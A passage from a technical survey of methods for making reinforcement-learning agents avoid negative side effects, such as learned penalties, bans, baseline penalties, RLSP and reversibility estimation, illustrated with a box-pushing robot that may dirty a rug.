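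*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a baseline to judge an agent's performance rather than to penalise change. The baseline is the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent, and performance below it counts as detrimental. A robot that knocks over a vase without doing anything useful falls below the baseline, but not far enough to count as a catastrophe. To judge whether performance is low enough to be catastrophic, the paper adds a second reference value, for a world whose course is unrelated to what people want. An agent that removes carbon dioxide from the air would score above the baseline, even though a penalty on all change would count against it.

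## What each method does when the state leaves something out

Learned penalties, bans and baseline penalties all evaluate a plan by the features in the agent's state, so Saisubramanian and colleagues say that all three rely heavily on how accurately the state represents the environment. They separately make a similar point about attainable utility and future-task methods. These methods assume that the state is sufficient for calculating deviations, so they don't directly apply where the state doesn't match the environment.

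This claim is about degree. It doesn't imply that a missing feature always leads to harm, or that the three families need the same features for the same reasons. The survey makes the claim briefly and without proof, as a reason for people to change the environment instead.

A simple argument supports it. Let φ(x) be the agent's description of a real situation x. If the description leaves out the rug, a push over the rug looks the same as a push over bare floor:

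φ(rug) = φ(bare floor)

Any penalty R_N that the agent computes from its description must then be the same for both:

R_N(φ(rug), push) = R_N(φ(bare floor), push)

Constraints and deviation measures have the same problem, because they score two outcomes identically if the agent's state represents them identically. A larger λ multiplies both penalties by the same factor, so they stay equal. More slack lets the agent take a longer route but gives it no reason to choose one that avoids the rug. Changing the baseline doesn't help either, because the agent describes the baseline with the same features.

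The missing feature causes harm only if the two situations call for different actions. Ramakrishnan and colleagues accordingly define a blind spot as a state in which the agent's chosen action would be unacceptable in at least one of the real situations that look like that state. If Routes A and B took the same number of pushes and the rug always lay on Route A, a robot that always took Route B would never need to detect the rug.

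Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, give a measure of how much a learner can lose this way. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights w* scaled to length 1. A matrix A turns the true features into the ones the learner observes. The "teaching risk" is

ρ = max ⟨w*, v⟩ over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1

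where v is a change in the true features that the learner can't detect. If two policies look the same to the learner, their true values differ by at most ρ times the distance between their feature totals.

Suppose the true reward gives a weight of −1 to each push and a further −5 to each push over the rug, but the robot counts only pushes. The teaching risk is then 5/√26, or about 0.98, where the maximum is 1. If the owner cares a tenth as much about the rug, so that the second weight is −0.5, the risk falls to 0.45. The danger therefore depends on how much people care about the missing feature and how much the agent's options differ in it.

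### The box-pushing robot without the rug

Suppose the robot's state includes its location and whether it is pushing the box, but not the surface type or how clean the rug is. The robot's location doesn't indicate where the rug is.

**Policy update.** A person labels every push on both routes with the exact harm it does. Two of the 14 labels are 5 and the other 12 are 0. The pushes all look alike to the robot, so its best prediction for each one is the average, 10/14, or about 0.71.

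| Route | Pushes | Real harm | Predicted harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, over the rug | 6 | 10 | 4.3 |
| B, around the rug | 8 | 0 | 5.7 |

The learned penalty is lower for Route A, which ruins the rug. Slack makes no difference, because Route A now looks better on both the task and predicted harm. More labels don't help either, because they only make the robot's estimate of the average harm per push more precise. As long as that average is above zero, eight pushes have a higher predicted total harm than six.

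Inverse reward design doesn't protect the rug either. Unlike the lava in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' experiments, the rug doesn't affect the robot's inputs, so there is no reward weight for it that worst-case planning could treat as uncertain.

**Constrained optimisation.** Neither route now changes any locked or unknown feature. The linear program excludes no states and returns Route A, with a reward of −6. The list of relevant features is empty, so the robot asks no questions. Route A even meets the definition of a safely-optimal policy.

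This failure is harder to notice than the failure of policy update, where a robot learning from feedback gets labels of 0 and 5 for what looks like the same push. The conflicting labels suggest that something is missing from the state, and a robot that follows a ban gets no such sign.

**Baseline penalties.** If the deviation measure ignores the box and the robot, which are supposed to move, the room matches the baseline on both routes. The deviation is zero, so Route A is worth −6 and Route B is worth −8 whatever λ is. If the measure also counts the displaced box, an inaction baseline adds a penalty after every push. Route A then gets six penalties and Route B gets eight, so raising λ increases Route A's advantage over Route B and, if λ is high enough, makes the robot stay put.

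Changing the deviation measure doesn't help when the agent's state leaves out whether the rug is dirty. Relative reachability averages over the states in the agent's model, and none of them includes that information. Attainable utility preservation can use any number of auxiliary rewards, but each one is a function of the same incomplete state.

### Experiments with features removed

In 2022, Saisubramanian and colleagues tested policy update with features missing from the agent's state. For box-pushing, they removed the surface type, so the agent had to predict harm from whether it was pushing the box. For driving, they removed the puddles and pedestrians and left only the car's speed. The agent could then distinguish only two cases in each domain, down from six in box-pushing and eight in driving. It became worse at learning about harm and avoiding it, whether it learned from people or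 by exploring. The researchers explain that the agent could now receive conflicting feedback for the same state and action.

The driving result shows that a feature left in the state can be informative but insufficient. Driving slowly never splashes anyone, so even average penalties correctly identify the slow speed as safer, but they don't identify where the car should slow down. Suppose a road takes 20 moves and has three puddles. Slowing down only at the puddles adds 3 to the cost, while driving slowly all the way adds 20. A slack of 15%, about the most these tasks needed, would let the car slow down for three moves, but only one of the 1,140 ways to choose those moves covers all the puddles.

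One proposal is for the agent to use the expected penalty when one state covers several real situations. This is reasonable if the same action is safest in all of them and the agent can take it every time without losing too much reward. It doesn't help the box-pushing robot, because averaging the penalty leads it to choose the wrong route.

The same study compared the two-objective method with a version of relative reachability. That version did poorly no matter how much feedback the agent received, but with a perfect model of harm it did much better, sometimes nearly as well as an agent that knew all the harm in advance.

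This is weak evidence about state representation. The state included the surface type throughout, so a missing feature can't explain the poor result. The researchers had also adapted the method by calculating deviations from a learned model of harm, because the original relied on assumptions that did not hold in their setting. Their own method reduced harm substantially with the same kind of feedback. The comparison does show that a penalty can fail because the agent's knowledge of harm is inaccurate, even when the state includes every relevant feature.

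The experiments therefore directly support the claim only for methods that learn from feedback. For bans and baseline penalties, the claim depends on the argument from identical descriptions.

### What each family needs

All three families fail when the rug is missing altogether, but they need different things in order to work.

| Requirement | Policy update | Constrained optimisation | Baseline penalties |
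|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | One that separates harmful actions from harmless ones, such as surface type | One that the harm changes, such as the rug's cleanliness | One that the harm changes and the deviation measure counts |
| Transition model | Needed to plan a route, but feedback can identify the harm | Needed to predict which features each action changes | Needed to predict changes and, for some measures, what the agent could still do afterwards |
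| Prediction of inaction | Not needed | Not needed, if features change only when the agent changes them | Needed, except with a starting-state baseline |
| Human feedback | Labels, corrections or a written reward that the agent can connect to its features | Answers about which features may change | Not needed in the basic form |

Surface type alone is enough for policy update but not for the other two families of methods. The surface under the robot changes only because the robot moves, so a designer would naturally treat it as free to change, like the robot's location. Once the robot leaves the rug, the surface type also shows no lasting difference from the baseline.

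A wrong transition model also affects the families differently. Suppose the state includes both surface type and cleanliness, but the robot's model predicts that the rug will stay clean. The feedback method still works, because a person has labelled the push itself as harmful. Under a ban, the linear program allows Route A, because the model predicts no state with a dirty rug. A robot that plans with a baseline penalty also takes Route A, because it predicts no deviation from the baseline.

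However, a robot with this fault could notice its mistake. After the first push over the rug, it observes a dirty rug where its model predicted a clean one. It could then stop, having done 5 units of harm instead of 10. If the state has no feature for the rug, the robot's observation still matches its prediction after the damage.

In their work on reduced models, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein correct the transition model only where it matters most. Their planner considers every outcome of an action in states with at least an estimated 0.25 chance of leading to a risky state, and only the most likely outcome in other states. This reduced the problems caused by ignoring outcomes without affecting the running time. But someone has to supply the features that mark a state as risky, so this method also depends on the state representation.

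Extra features also cause trouble for some methods. Suppose the state records the dust on each square of bare floor, and pushing the box disturbs it. Nobody cares about the dust. A deviation measure that counts changed features scores Route A at 5, for four patches of dust and the rug, and Route B at 8, so the penalty again favours the route that changes the rug. Under a ban, the robot can't move the box until the owner has permitted every change on one of the routes. The feedback method works best here because, with enough labels, it can learn to leave dust out of the penalty.

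This is a reason to use the coarser state descriptions that Lindner and colleagues discuss. In their example, an agent that forecasts demand for an online shop shouldn't model each customer separately if broader totals are enough. Adding detail to the state is therefore only a partial answer for baseline methods. They need features for the things people care about, and they must either leave out other features or use a measure that gives them little weight.

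### When the objective leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) show in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that an agent's indifference to something can lead to much worse than chance harm. In their model, a person values L attributes of the world, but the agent's objective includes only J of them, with J < L. The person's utility U is continuous and strictly increasing, so more of any attribute is always better. A shared limit, C(s) ≤ 0, determines which states are possible. C is also continuous and strictly increasing, so once the limit is reached, raising one attribute means lowering another.

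Their first theorem concerns an agent whose objective is continuous and strictly increasing in the attributes it includes. If the agent's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute has its lowest possible value in that state. Otherwise, the agent could lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise an included one.

The researchers give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being, but reward it only for the first two. None of the four attributes can fall below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. If all four start at 5, the total utility is 20. The system maximizes its reward by raising revenue and engagement to about 7.1 each and reducing the other two to 0, which lowers the total utility to about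 14.1.

A loss of that size may be tolerable. The second theorem gives the condition under which the loss has no limit. Choose any utility level u, however low. If at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimising the incomplete objective eventually brings the person's utility down to u or lower. This holds for every u and every incomplete objective of this kind if and only if the set

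{ s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u }

is compact, meaning closed and bounded, for every u. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or worse than u. Diminishing returns help to produce this condition, because each further gain in a favoured attribute is worth less to the person.

The box-pushing robot doesn't meet these conditions. Dirtying the rug does at most 10 units of harm on Route A, and the robot stops when it delivers the box. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a disaster. But the robot still has a small incentive of the same kind, since dirtying the rug saves it 2 pushes. It has no such incentive to damage things that don't compete with the task, such as a picture on a wall it never approaches.

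The theorems concern what the objective omits, but an agent may still have features for those things. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if such an agent holds every omitted attribute at its starting value, and its objective matches the person's utility for the attributes it includes, any gain in the objective is an equal gain for the person. They acknowledge that it is hard to make an agent protect a large and unknown set of attributes. Bans and baseline penalties are similarly meant to limit changes to things the objective omits. A ban can still protect the rug if it is missing only from the objective, but if the rug is also missing from the state, the agent can't deliberately hold its condition constant.

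A person who can observe all the attributes could instead keep changing the objective. In the worst case, this doesn't help, because the agent might destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain, and the person's only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the agent doesn't waste resources. They also assume that U is concave and C is convex, both with smooth derivatives. The person can then choose attributes by their sensitivity:

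sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

An attribute's sensitivity is how much utility the person gains from it for each unit of the shared limit it uses. If the objective always contains the most sensitive attributes and the person updates it often enough, utility rises until the J + 1 highest sensitivities are equal.

Combining regular updates with protection for omitted attributes gives a stronger result. At each step, the objective contains only the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and the agent holds the others constant. In the recommendation example, the sensitivity of an attribute with value s is 1/(2s), so the person always names the attributes with the smallest and largest values. Suppose the four values start at 8, 2, 4 and 4, for a total of 18. Trading the 8 against the 2 makes both about 5.8 and raises the total to 19.7. Two more trades bring every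 attribute to 5 and the total to 20, the maximum. The researchers prove that this procedure converges to an optimal state under their assumptions. It still requires an agent that can hold the remaining attributes constant and a person who notices every attribute that matters.

### Features that can stand in for the missing one

An agent doesn't need a feature called "rug" if another feature gives it the same information. In a home where the rug never moves, location is enough for a robot that learns from feedback. The robot learns from the labels that two squares on Route A each have a penalty of 5, so it predicts 10 units of harm for Route A and none for Route B.

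If the owner moves the rug onto Route B, the robot still takes that route, because it has learned to avoid the squares where the rug used to be. It does 10 units of harm and makes two unnecessary pushes. A robot that had learned nothing would take Route A and leave the rug clean.

Location is less useful to the other two families. If the robot treated its own location as locked, it couldn't move. Both routes also end in the same place, so comparing the robot's final location with a baseline doesn't show which route it took.

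Two experiments gave different results for a robot whose state contained only its location and whether it was pushing the box. In *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021), a person approved or rejected the robot's actions. This feedback didn't help when the robot avoided only the rejected actions, because the alternatives could be just as harmful. When the robot generalised from the feedback to other states, harm fell somewhat, probably because location partly made up for the missing rug feature. In the 2022 study, Saisubramanian and colleagues reported that feedback failed to reduce harm in a similar test. They attributed this to both the limited state and the slack, which was zero, so neither experiment isolates how much location can help.

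Other features can also carry partial information about what the state leaves out. A car with no feature for ambulances may still have features for a vehicle's size and colour. Ramakrishnan and colleagues assume such correlations exist, and use them to predict where the agent is likely to make a mistake so that it can ask for help. They prefer this to changing the policy, because situations that look the same to the agent may need different actions. They also note that no number of "safe" labels can prove that a state is safe, since the next real situation with the same description may be different. One "unsafe" label is enough to identify a blind spot if it comes from direct feedback on the agent's action.

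One test of the idea used a game where the agent catches falling fruit. Some fruit is harmful, but the agent has no feature for the type of fruit. Harmful fruit falls only on the right side of the screen, so position helps predict where the blind spots are. With strict labels from randomly chosen states, the agent predicted blind spots in new states with an F1 score of 0.99, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. With labels from corrections, which cover fewer kinds of state, the score was 0.46.

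In another game, the agent flies a bird between pipes and can't tell which pipes are dangerous to approach from high up. Its average reward was −319 when it never asked for help and 13 when it always asked. When it learned its blind spots from a strict reviewer's corrections, it asked 21% of the time and averaged −147. The correlated features therefore gave it about half the improvement that always asking did.

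Another option is to restrict the agent to familiar behaviour. People walk around rugs, vases and sleeping cats, so an agent that copies their routes can avoid some harms that nobody has described to it. Suppose the rug lies on the short route in half of all rooms and never on the long one, and a person takes the long route only when the rug is in the way. A robot that can't detect the rug but copies how often the person takes each route will take the long one half the time, whether or not the rug is there. It crosses the rug in a quarter of all rooms and makes an unnecessary detour in another quarter. A robot that only minimises pushes crosses the rug in half of all rooms.

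Copying a demonstration requires less from the state than a penalty or a ban does, but the result still depends on what the robot copies. If it matches only the number of pushes in a demonstration of Route B, it can take any route with eight pushes, including one that crosses the rug. Haug and colleagues give an example with five cells in a row, worth −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The learner can tell only whether it is in the middle cell. A teacher demonstrates the best policy, which is to go right and move back and forth between the last two cells. The learner could match everything it observes in the demonstration by going left and moving between the two worst cells.

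The teacher can reduce this risk by demonstrating a worse policy. If the teacher moves between the middle cell and the one worth 0.5, the learner's only other way to match the demonstration is to move between the middle cell and the one worth −0.5. In larger simulated grids, Haug and colleagues found that learners often performed well even when the teaching risk was fairly high, though their results varied less when the risk was low. A robot could avoid the ambiguity by copying a person's route square by square, but if someone moved the rug, the copied route would no longer protect it.

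## Whether a learned representation can supply what the designer left out

If a robot learns its features from raw observations, the designer doesn't have to list them, and an object the designer forgot can still become part of the robot's state. For example, a camera image of a room shows the rug even if the designer never listed rugs as a feature.

The robot would also need a reason to protect the rug, because it could represent whether the rug is clean without knowing that anyone minds dirt. Researchers have tried to derive that reason from the agent's ability to pursue other goals, how people have already arranged a room, and the order in which events tend to happen.

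### A penalty based on screenshots

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a game for testing whether agents avoid side effects that nobody has listed for them. It builds on Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which every cell is alive or dead. A dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three living neighbours, a living cell dies if it has fewer than two or more than three, and all other cells stay as they are. The agent moves around the grid adding and removing living cells. It earns three points for each cell it adds to a blue target area and one for each red cell it removes. Green patterns don't affect its reward, but they are often fragile, and a disturbance can spread from cell to cell.

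The benchmark scores side effects by comparing where the green cells end up with where they would have been if the agent had done nothing. The score is an earth mover's distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one arrangement into the other. Moving a cell n squares counts as tanh(n/5), so a cell one square away adds 0.20, a cell five squares away adds 0.76, and a cell that has vanished adds 1. Wainwright and Eckersley use this score only for testing, because an agent trained on it would learn to protect green cells without learning to avoid side effects in general.

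Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied attainable utility preservation (AUP) to SafeLife. AUP penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue auxiliary goals. In the 2019 gridworlds, each auxiliary goal gave every state a random value, but SafeLife has billions of states, far too many for that. The agent therefore learns a compressed description first:

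1. It acts at random for 100,000 steps and records what the screen shows, shrunk and converted to brightness values.
2. It trains an autoencoder on these images. An autoencoder is a neural network with two halves: an encoder that compresses each image into a short code, and a decoder that tries to rebuild the image from the code. In the main experiments, the code is a single number.
3. It uses that number as its auxiliary reward. For longer codes, the researchers draw a random weight between 0 and 1 for each number and use the weighted sum.
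4. It spends a million steps learning how much auxiliary reward each action leads to.
5. It trains on the task for another 3.9 million steps, with an AUP penalty calculated from those values. The weight λ rises gradually from 0.001 to 0.1, because an agent that faces a large penalty too early may learn to do nothing.

The researchers compared AUP with an agent that had no penalty and with one that lost reward for every cell that differed from its starting value. The table shows AUP's figures relative to the agent with no penalty.

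| Task | AUP's reward | AUP's side effects | Agent penalised for every changed cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add cells to target areas | Higher | 28% | Few side effects, but less reward than AUP |
| The same, with more green patterns | Lower | 63% | Fewer side effects and less reward than AUP |
| The same, with yellow cells appearing at random | 111% | 39% | Usually no reward at all |
| Remove red cells | Similar | About 75% | Far fewer side effects, but less reward than AUP |

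The simple penalty did well on side effects when nothing moved by itself, because in that case it measured nearly the same thing as the benchmark's score. It failed when yellow cells kept appearing. AUP reduced side effects on every task, but by only a quarter when the agent had to remove red cells. All these results come from levels the agents had trained on.

The AUP experiment left green cells out of the reward but kept them in the agent's observations. Only the encoder used the shrunken images. The rest of the agent worked from the game's own record of the cells around it, including the green ones. The result supports the hopeful view because nobody told the agent that green cells mattered, but the experiment didn't test the case in which the agent's state leaves out the rug.

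A one-number code is also unlikely to describe each green pattern separately. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying patterns makes many goals harder to achieve, so the loss will affect almost any single auxiliary goal. When they replaced the encoder with a random weighted sum of the image's brightness values, the method still nearly halved side effects in the levels with yellow cells but reduced them only slightly on the other tasks, so the encoder seems to have helped.

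### How long the code should be

Turner and colleagues tried codes of 1, 4, 16 and 64 numbers on the first task in the table. Longer codes can record more of what is in a level, but they usually led to more side effects. Auxiliary rewards based on longer codes were harder to learn, so the penalty probably relied on worse estimates of their value. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards instead of one also did not help, which surprised the researchers because extra rewards had reduced side effects in the gridworlds.

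The results also depended on how many levels the agent trained on. With a one-number code, the agent earned less task reward as the number of levels rose, perhaps because one number can't describe many different levels. When every episode used a new level, a code of 16 numbers significantly reduced side effects without lowering the reward.

Designers who use an autoencoder still have to choose the length of its code, which limits how much the agent can represent. A code that is too short may leave out the rug, while one that is too long may keep the agent from learning the auxiliary values well enough for the penalty to be useful. The right length seems to depend on how varied the rooms are, which a designer may not know before the robot reaches people's homes.

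### What an arranged room shows about its owner

In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) infer what counts as harm from the state of the room a robot enters. People have usually been acting in the room before the robot arrives, so if a vase in a busy spot is still intact, they have probably taken care not to break it.

Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), assumes that a person's reward is a weighted sum of features, θᵀf(s). The probability of finding the room in state s₀ is then

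p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ), summed over every past τ that ends in s₀

A past is more probable if a person with weights θ would have been likely to choose the actions in it. RLSP searches for the weights that make the observed room most probable. The robot then combines these weights with the reward for its task and plans with the result.

Suppose an owner has pushed one box across a room by Route A, which dirties the rug, or Route B, which doesn't, and the rug is still clean. Suppose also that people choose a route with probability proportional to e raised to the power of its reward. An owner who doesn't mind dirt values Route A at −6 and Route B at −8, and so takes Route B only 12% of the time. An owner who does mind values Route A at −16, and so almost always takes Route B. If the robot initially considers the two kinds of owner equally likely, the clean rug raises the probability that this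 owner minds to 89%. If the rug is still clean after a second box, the probability rises to 99%.

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP against three other agents in small gridworlds. One followed the task reward alone, one lost reward whenever the room's features differed from their starting values, and one used relative reachability with an inaction baseline.

| Environment | Task reward only | Penalty on changed features | Relative reachability | RLSP |
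|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the robot's path | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Moving toy train that breaks if stepped on | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Apples that the owner has been picking | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Train that needs batteries, mentioned in the task | Pass | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Pass |
| Train that needs batteries, not mentioned in the task | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
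| Vase far from the owner's usual path | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The agent with a penalty on changed features broke the toy train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is. In the battery environments, the owner had already used one of two batteries to keep the train running. RLSP inferred that the owner wanted a working train, so the robot fetched the other battery. The baseline methods counted taking the battery as a side effect. RLSP can therefore distinguish some changes people want from changes they don't, unlike a penalty on all change. It can also give the robot work that nobody asked for, such as picking apples, and Shah and colleagues are unsure whether that is desirable.

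RLSP broke the distant vase because the owner would never have walked near it, so finding it intact was no evidence that the owner cared about it. The same would happen with a rug in a corner where nobody pushes boxes, since it would stay clean whether or not the owner cared about it. RLSP did save the vase when the robot was unsure where the owner had started, because it then considered pasts in which the owner had to walk around the vase. RLSP can also miss things that people value but have never had to look after. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which people's actions did not put there.

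RLSP can replace some human feedback, but somebody still has to supply its list of features, and it needs a known transition model. In the vase room, the features were the number of broken vases, whether the robot was standing on carpet, and its position at each door. The robot needs the transition model to work out whether the owner kept the vase intact or whether nothing could have broken it. If the list left out the rug's cleanliness, the robot would learn nothing from a clean rug.

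### Simulating the past with learned features

A later method, Deep RLSP, learns the features as well (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021, *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*). It first trains an autoencoder on data from the environment and uses its encoding as the feature vector φ. The features are learned separately because a single observed state contains too little information to determine both the features and their weights. An agent that tried to learn both from that state might learn to reward only that exact state.

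Going through every possible past is feasible only in a small gridworld. Deep RLSP instead trains one network to guess which action a person has just taken and another to guess the state before that action. It then repeats three steps:

1. Simulate backwards from the observed state to a possible earlier one, and total the features along the way.
2. Simulate forwards from that earlier state, using the policy that is best for the current weights, and total the features again.
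3. Change the weights in the direction of the first total minus the second.

Suppose the observed room contains an intact vase, but the current weights favour breaking it. The vase stays intact in the backward simulation but breaks in the forward one, so the update raises the reward for intact vases.

The researchers tested Deep RLSP on simulated bodies that run, hop or balance a pole. They gave it between 1 and 50 states from an expert's behaviour, but never the reward. With ten states, a running robot scored 6,917, compared with 13,236 for an agent trained on the true reward. A pole-balancing agent scored 335 out of 1,000. From a single state, Deep RLSP also learned to balance a simulated two-legged cheetah on its front leg fairly well.

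A much simpler method ignored the past and rewarded states whose learned features resembled those of the observed states. It scored 12,829 on running backwards, compared with 7,917 for Deep RLSP, but only 3 on balancing the pole. The learned features seem to have been enough for running, while balancing depended on simulating the past. The networks that simulate the past were hard to train, and Lindner and colleagues limited them to about ten steps because their errors build up.

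The autoencoder in these experiments normally learned from random behaviour. A pole falls over quickly when the agent moves at random, so the networks would never have learned what a balanced pole looks like. The researchers had to add examples from an expert who could already balance it. Similarly, a robot that has trained only in bare rooms may not learn a useful feature for rugs.

In the side-effect gridworlds, Lindner and colleagues gave Deep RLSP the original hand-written features instead of learned ones. A door in the vase room is only a location, and nothing about its appearance would lead an autoencoder to treat it as important. With the hand-written features, Deep RLSP behaved as desired wherever the original RLSP did. The researchers think it could also help agents avoid side effects, but these experiments don't test whether it can do so with learned features.

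### Learning which changes are permanent

Relative reachability needs a model of which states the agent can get back to. In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) estimate this from the order of events. Vases go from intact to broken but not back, so a robot with pictures of both can tell which came first. A robot that wanders around a room visits the window before the door about as often as the reverse, so it can't tell the order from pictures of those two places.

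To learn this, a neural network receives pairs of observations from the same run in random order and predicts which came first. Let ψ(x, y) be the probability that y comes after x when both appear in a run. If action a in state s leads to s′, its empirical reversibility is the expected value of ψ(s′, s), the probability that the earlier state comes after the later one. Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that

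empirical reversibility ≥ ½ × the probability of returning to s

An action with an empirical reversibility of 0.05 therefore has at most a 10% chance of leading back to s. This bound holds for the policy that collected the data. A robot that always delivers boxes and never brings them back would see box positions in only one order, and might classify pushing a box as irreversible. So the method assumes that the agent's behaviour is varied and changes as it learns.

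Even varied behaviour may not reveal that an action can be undone if undoing it takes many steps. Grinsztajn and colleagues show a position in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, where undoing one push takes at least 17 moves. For an agent that chooses among four moves at random, their theorem guarantees only that the empirical reversibility of such a push is at least 0.25¹⁷/2, or about 3 in 100 billion, which is too small to distinguish the push from a permanent change. In practice, though, the network's estimates for Sokoban were highly accurate.

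The researchers used these estimates in two ways. The first adds a penalty for actions that seem hard to undo, though a large reward can still outweigh it. The second rejects any action whose estimated reversibility is below a threshold β and lets the policy choose again.

They tested both in a gridworld called Turf, which resembles the rug example. The agent earns a reward for reaching a goal, either by a stone path or across grass that turns brown when stepped on. The agent saw only a 10×10 image, with no feature for grass and no specific penalty for spoiling it. With the side-effect penalty, it learned to keep to the path. With a threshold of 0.2, it learned the task without ever stepping on grass.

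Of these experiments, Turf supports the hopeful view most clearly, since the network learned from the image alone that stepping on grass had a lasting effect. But it could learn this only from runs in which an agent spoiled grass. The threshold version used random runs collected before the task began, while the penalty version used the agent's own runs during the task. The threshold also needed tuning. Above 0.4, the agent rejected so many actions that it never reached the goal. In a different test, where wind pushed the agent towards a cliff, it sometimes needed a threshold as high as 0.4 to stay safe.

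*Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the method for relying on a single threshold, which designers have to retune for each environment, and for comparing observations only within a fixed period, which can miss longer routes back to an earlier state. The paper replaces the network with a running estimate of how often the agent manages to return, and adds an explicit step for undoing mistakes.

Permanence is also only a rough guide to harm, since the owner may mind a dirty rug even if the robot can clean it.

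### What a learned representation can miss

An autoencoder keeps the details that help it rebuild the image, which may not be the ones people care about. Suppose a camera image has 10,000 pixels, and a stain on the rug changes 20 of them by 0.2 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Leaving out the stain adds 20 × 0.2² = 0.8 to the squared error. If a shadow changes half the image by 0.1, leaving it out adds 5,000 × 0.1² = 50. A code with room for only one of them will record the shadow and omit the stain, even though people care more about the stain.

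Training on a different objective can keep information about the stain in the representation. Detecting the stain helps a network predict the order of events, since a clean rug always comes before a dirty one. That may be why the method worked in Turf, where the damage changed one pixel at a time. But if a clock were visible on the wall, the network could order every pair of images using the clock alone, without representing the rug, and every action would then look permanent.

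No training objective can recover what the sensors don't register. If the camera produces the same image whether or not the rug is dirty, the encoder produces the same code, and the argument about identical descriptions applies again. Deep RLSP assumes that its observed states contain all the relevant information. When they don't, Lindner and colleagues suggest adding memory with a recurrent network.

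Turner and colleagues say that AUP had not been evaluated in partially observable environments. Their SafeLife agent saw a 25×25-cell window around itself, which is large enough to cover nearly all of one of SafeLife's own 26×26 benchmark levels.

In 2022, Schimpf and Fluri listed open problems for relative reachability, AUP and the future-task method. They argue that such methods must work where the agent can't observe everything, and that current ones assume it can. They consider this less serious for AUP, which only needs the agent to be able to learn a value function in its environment. They ran no experiments to measure how badly the methods fail when the agent can't observe everything.

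Schimpf and Fluri also object that these methods need a warm-up period before they offer any protection. In SafeLife, the agent spent 1.1 million steps exploring and learning auxiliary values before the penalty began. A robot that did this in a real home could ruin the rug long before it learned to protect it. The warm-up could take place in a simulator, but they point out that what the agent learns there may not carry over to the real world. Grinsztajn and colleagues' approach offers a partial answer, because the network can learn from existing recordings, though these would have to include rugs getting dirty.

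### Errors in imagined futures

A baseline penalty compares what happens if the agent acts with what would happen if it did nothing, and a robot with a learned model has to predict at least one of these. If its model has a 1% chance at each step of wrongly predicting that a vase breaks, a prediction 50 steps ahead has a 39.5% chance of wrongly including a broken vase. If the errors in the two predictions are independent, the predictions differ about the vase 48% of the time, even when the robot's action doesn't affect it. Looking only one step ahead reduces this to 2%, but the robot then misses delayed effects.

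Schimpf and Fluri expect such errors to affect the future-task method most, because it has to keep simulating an imaginary inactive agent from the start. They also describe how the method could fail completely. If a second AI destroys nearly everything in the simulation, the inactive agent can no longer reach any future task's target, so the real agent's extra reward falls to zero and it maximises only its task reward again. This would happen even if the real agent had prevented the disaster, or if the model had wrongly predicted it.

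In SafeLife, AUP avoided long simulations by comparing the learned values of acting and of doing nothing at the current step. Its errors therefore come from those values rather than from simulation, which may explain why auxiliary rewards that were hard to learn gave less protection against side effects.

Little work since 2025 has directly tested side-effect penalties with learned world models or under partial observation. A learned world model is a network that predicts what follows from an action, usually as a compressed code. Recent research on these models is still relevant to whether they could support such a penalty.

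Resani and Shi (2026) point out in *Do-JEPA* that world models usually learn to predict what happens next, which doesn't require them to separate an action's effects from changes that merely coincide with it. In one test, an action affected one of four objects while three irrelevant variables tended to change with it. A model designed to assign each action to a single variable chose an irrelevant one every time. Prediction error didn't show whether a model had learned where an action took effect.

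To fix this, they run a simulator twice from the same state, once with the action and once with the agent doing nothing, and train the model to predict the difference. This is close to what a stepwise inaction baseline requires. Both runs use the same random events, so anything unrelated to the action cancels out. For one model that learned from images, this training reduced the error in predicted effects by 28.4% compared with a model trained on the same data without the comparison. Training a model this way from scratch made it worse at predicting what actually happened, but fine-tuning an existing model avoided this problem.

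In *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026), a compressed code trained for prediction didn't match the variables that actions targeted, and treating actions as direct changes to parts of that code made the results worse. *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (2026) adds a training term that makes the model predict the outcome of each intervention, so that differences between its predicted futures correspond to real consequences. Marklund and colleagues extend their definition of catastrophic performance to partially observable environments, with separate transition probabilities for a world in which nobody deploys the agent. This makes the comparison with that world well defined, but an agent would still have to estimate those probabilities.

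Resani and Shi's training method needs a simulator that can return to an exact earlier state. A robot in a real home can't return to the moment before it pushed the box and see what would have happened if it had waited. It would have to rely on a model trained in simulation, and that model could account for dirty rugs only if the simulator's designer had included rugs that get dirty.

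## Having people change the environment or add the missing information

An owner can keep a rug clean without teaching the robot about rugs, by laying a protective sheet over the rug and letting the robot push the box across it. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein call this environment shaping: making modest changes to an agent's surroundings so that it does less harm while carrying out its task. They argue that people know more about a room than the agent's state contains, and that rearranging the room is often much easier than correcting the agent's model. Companies already alter buildings to help robots work better. Amazon, for example, changed the layout of its warehouses, covered skylights to reduce glare and repositioned the air conditioning.

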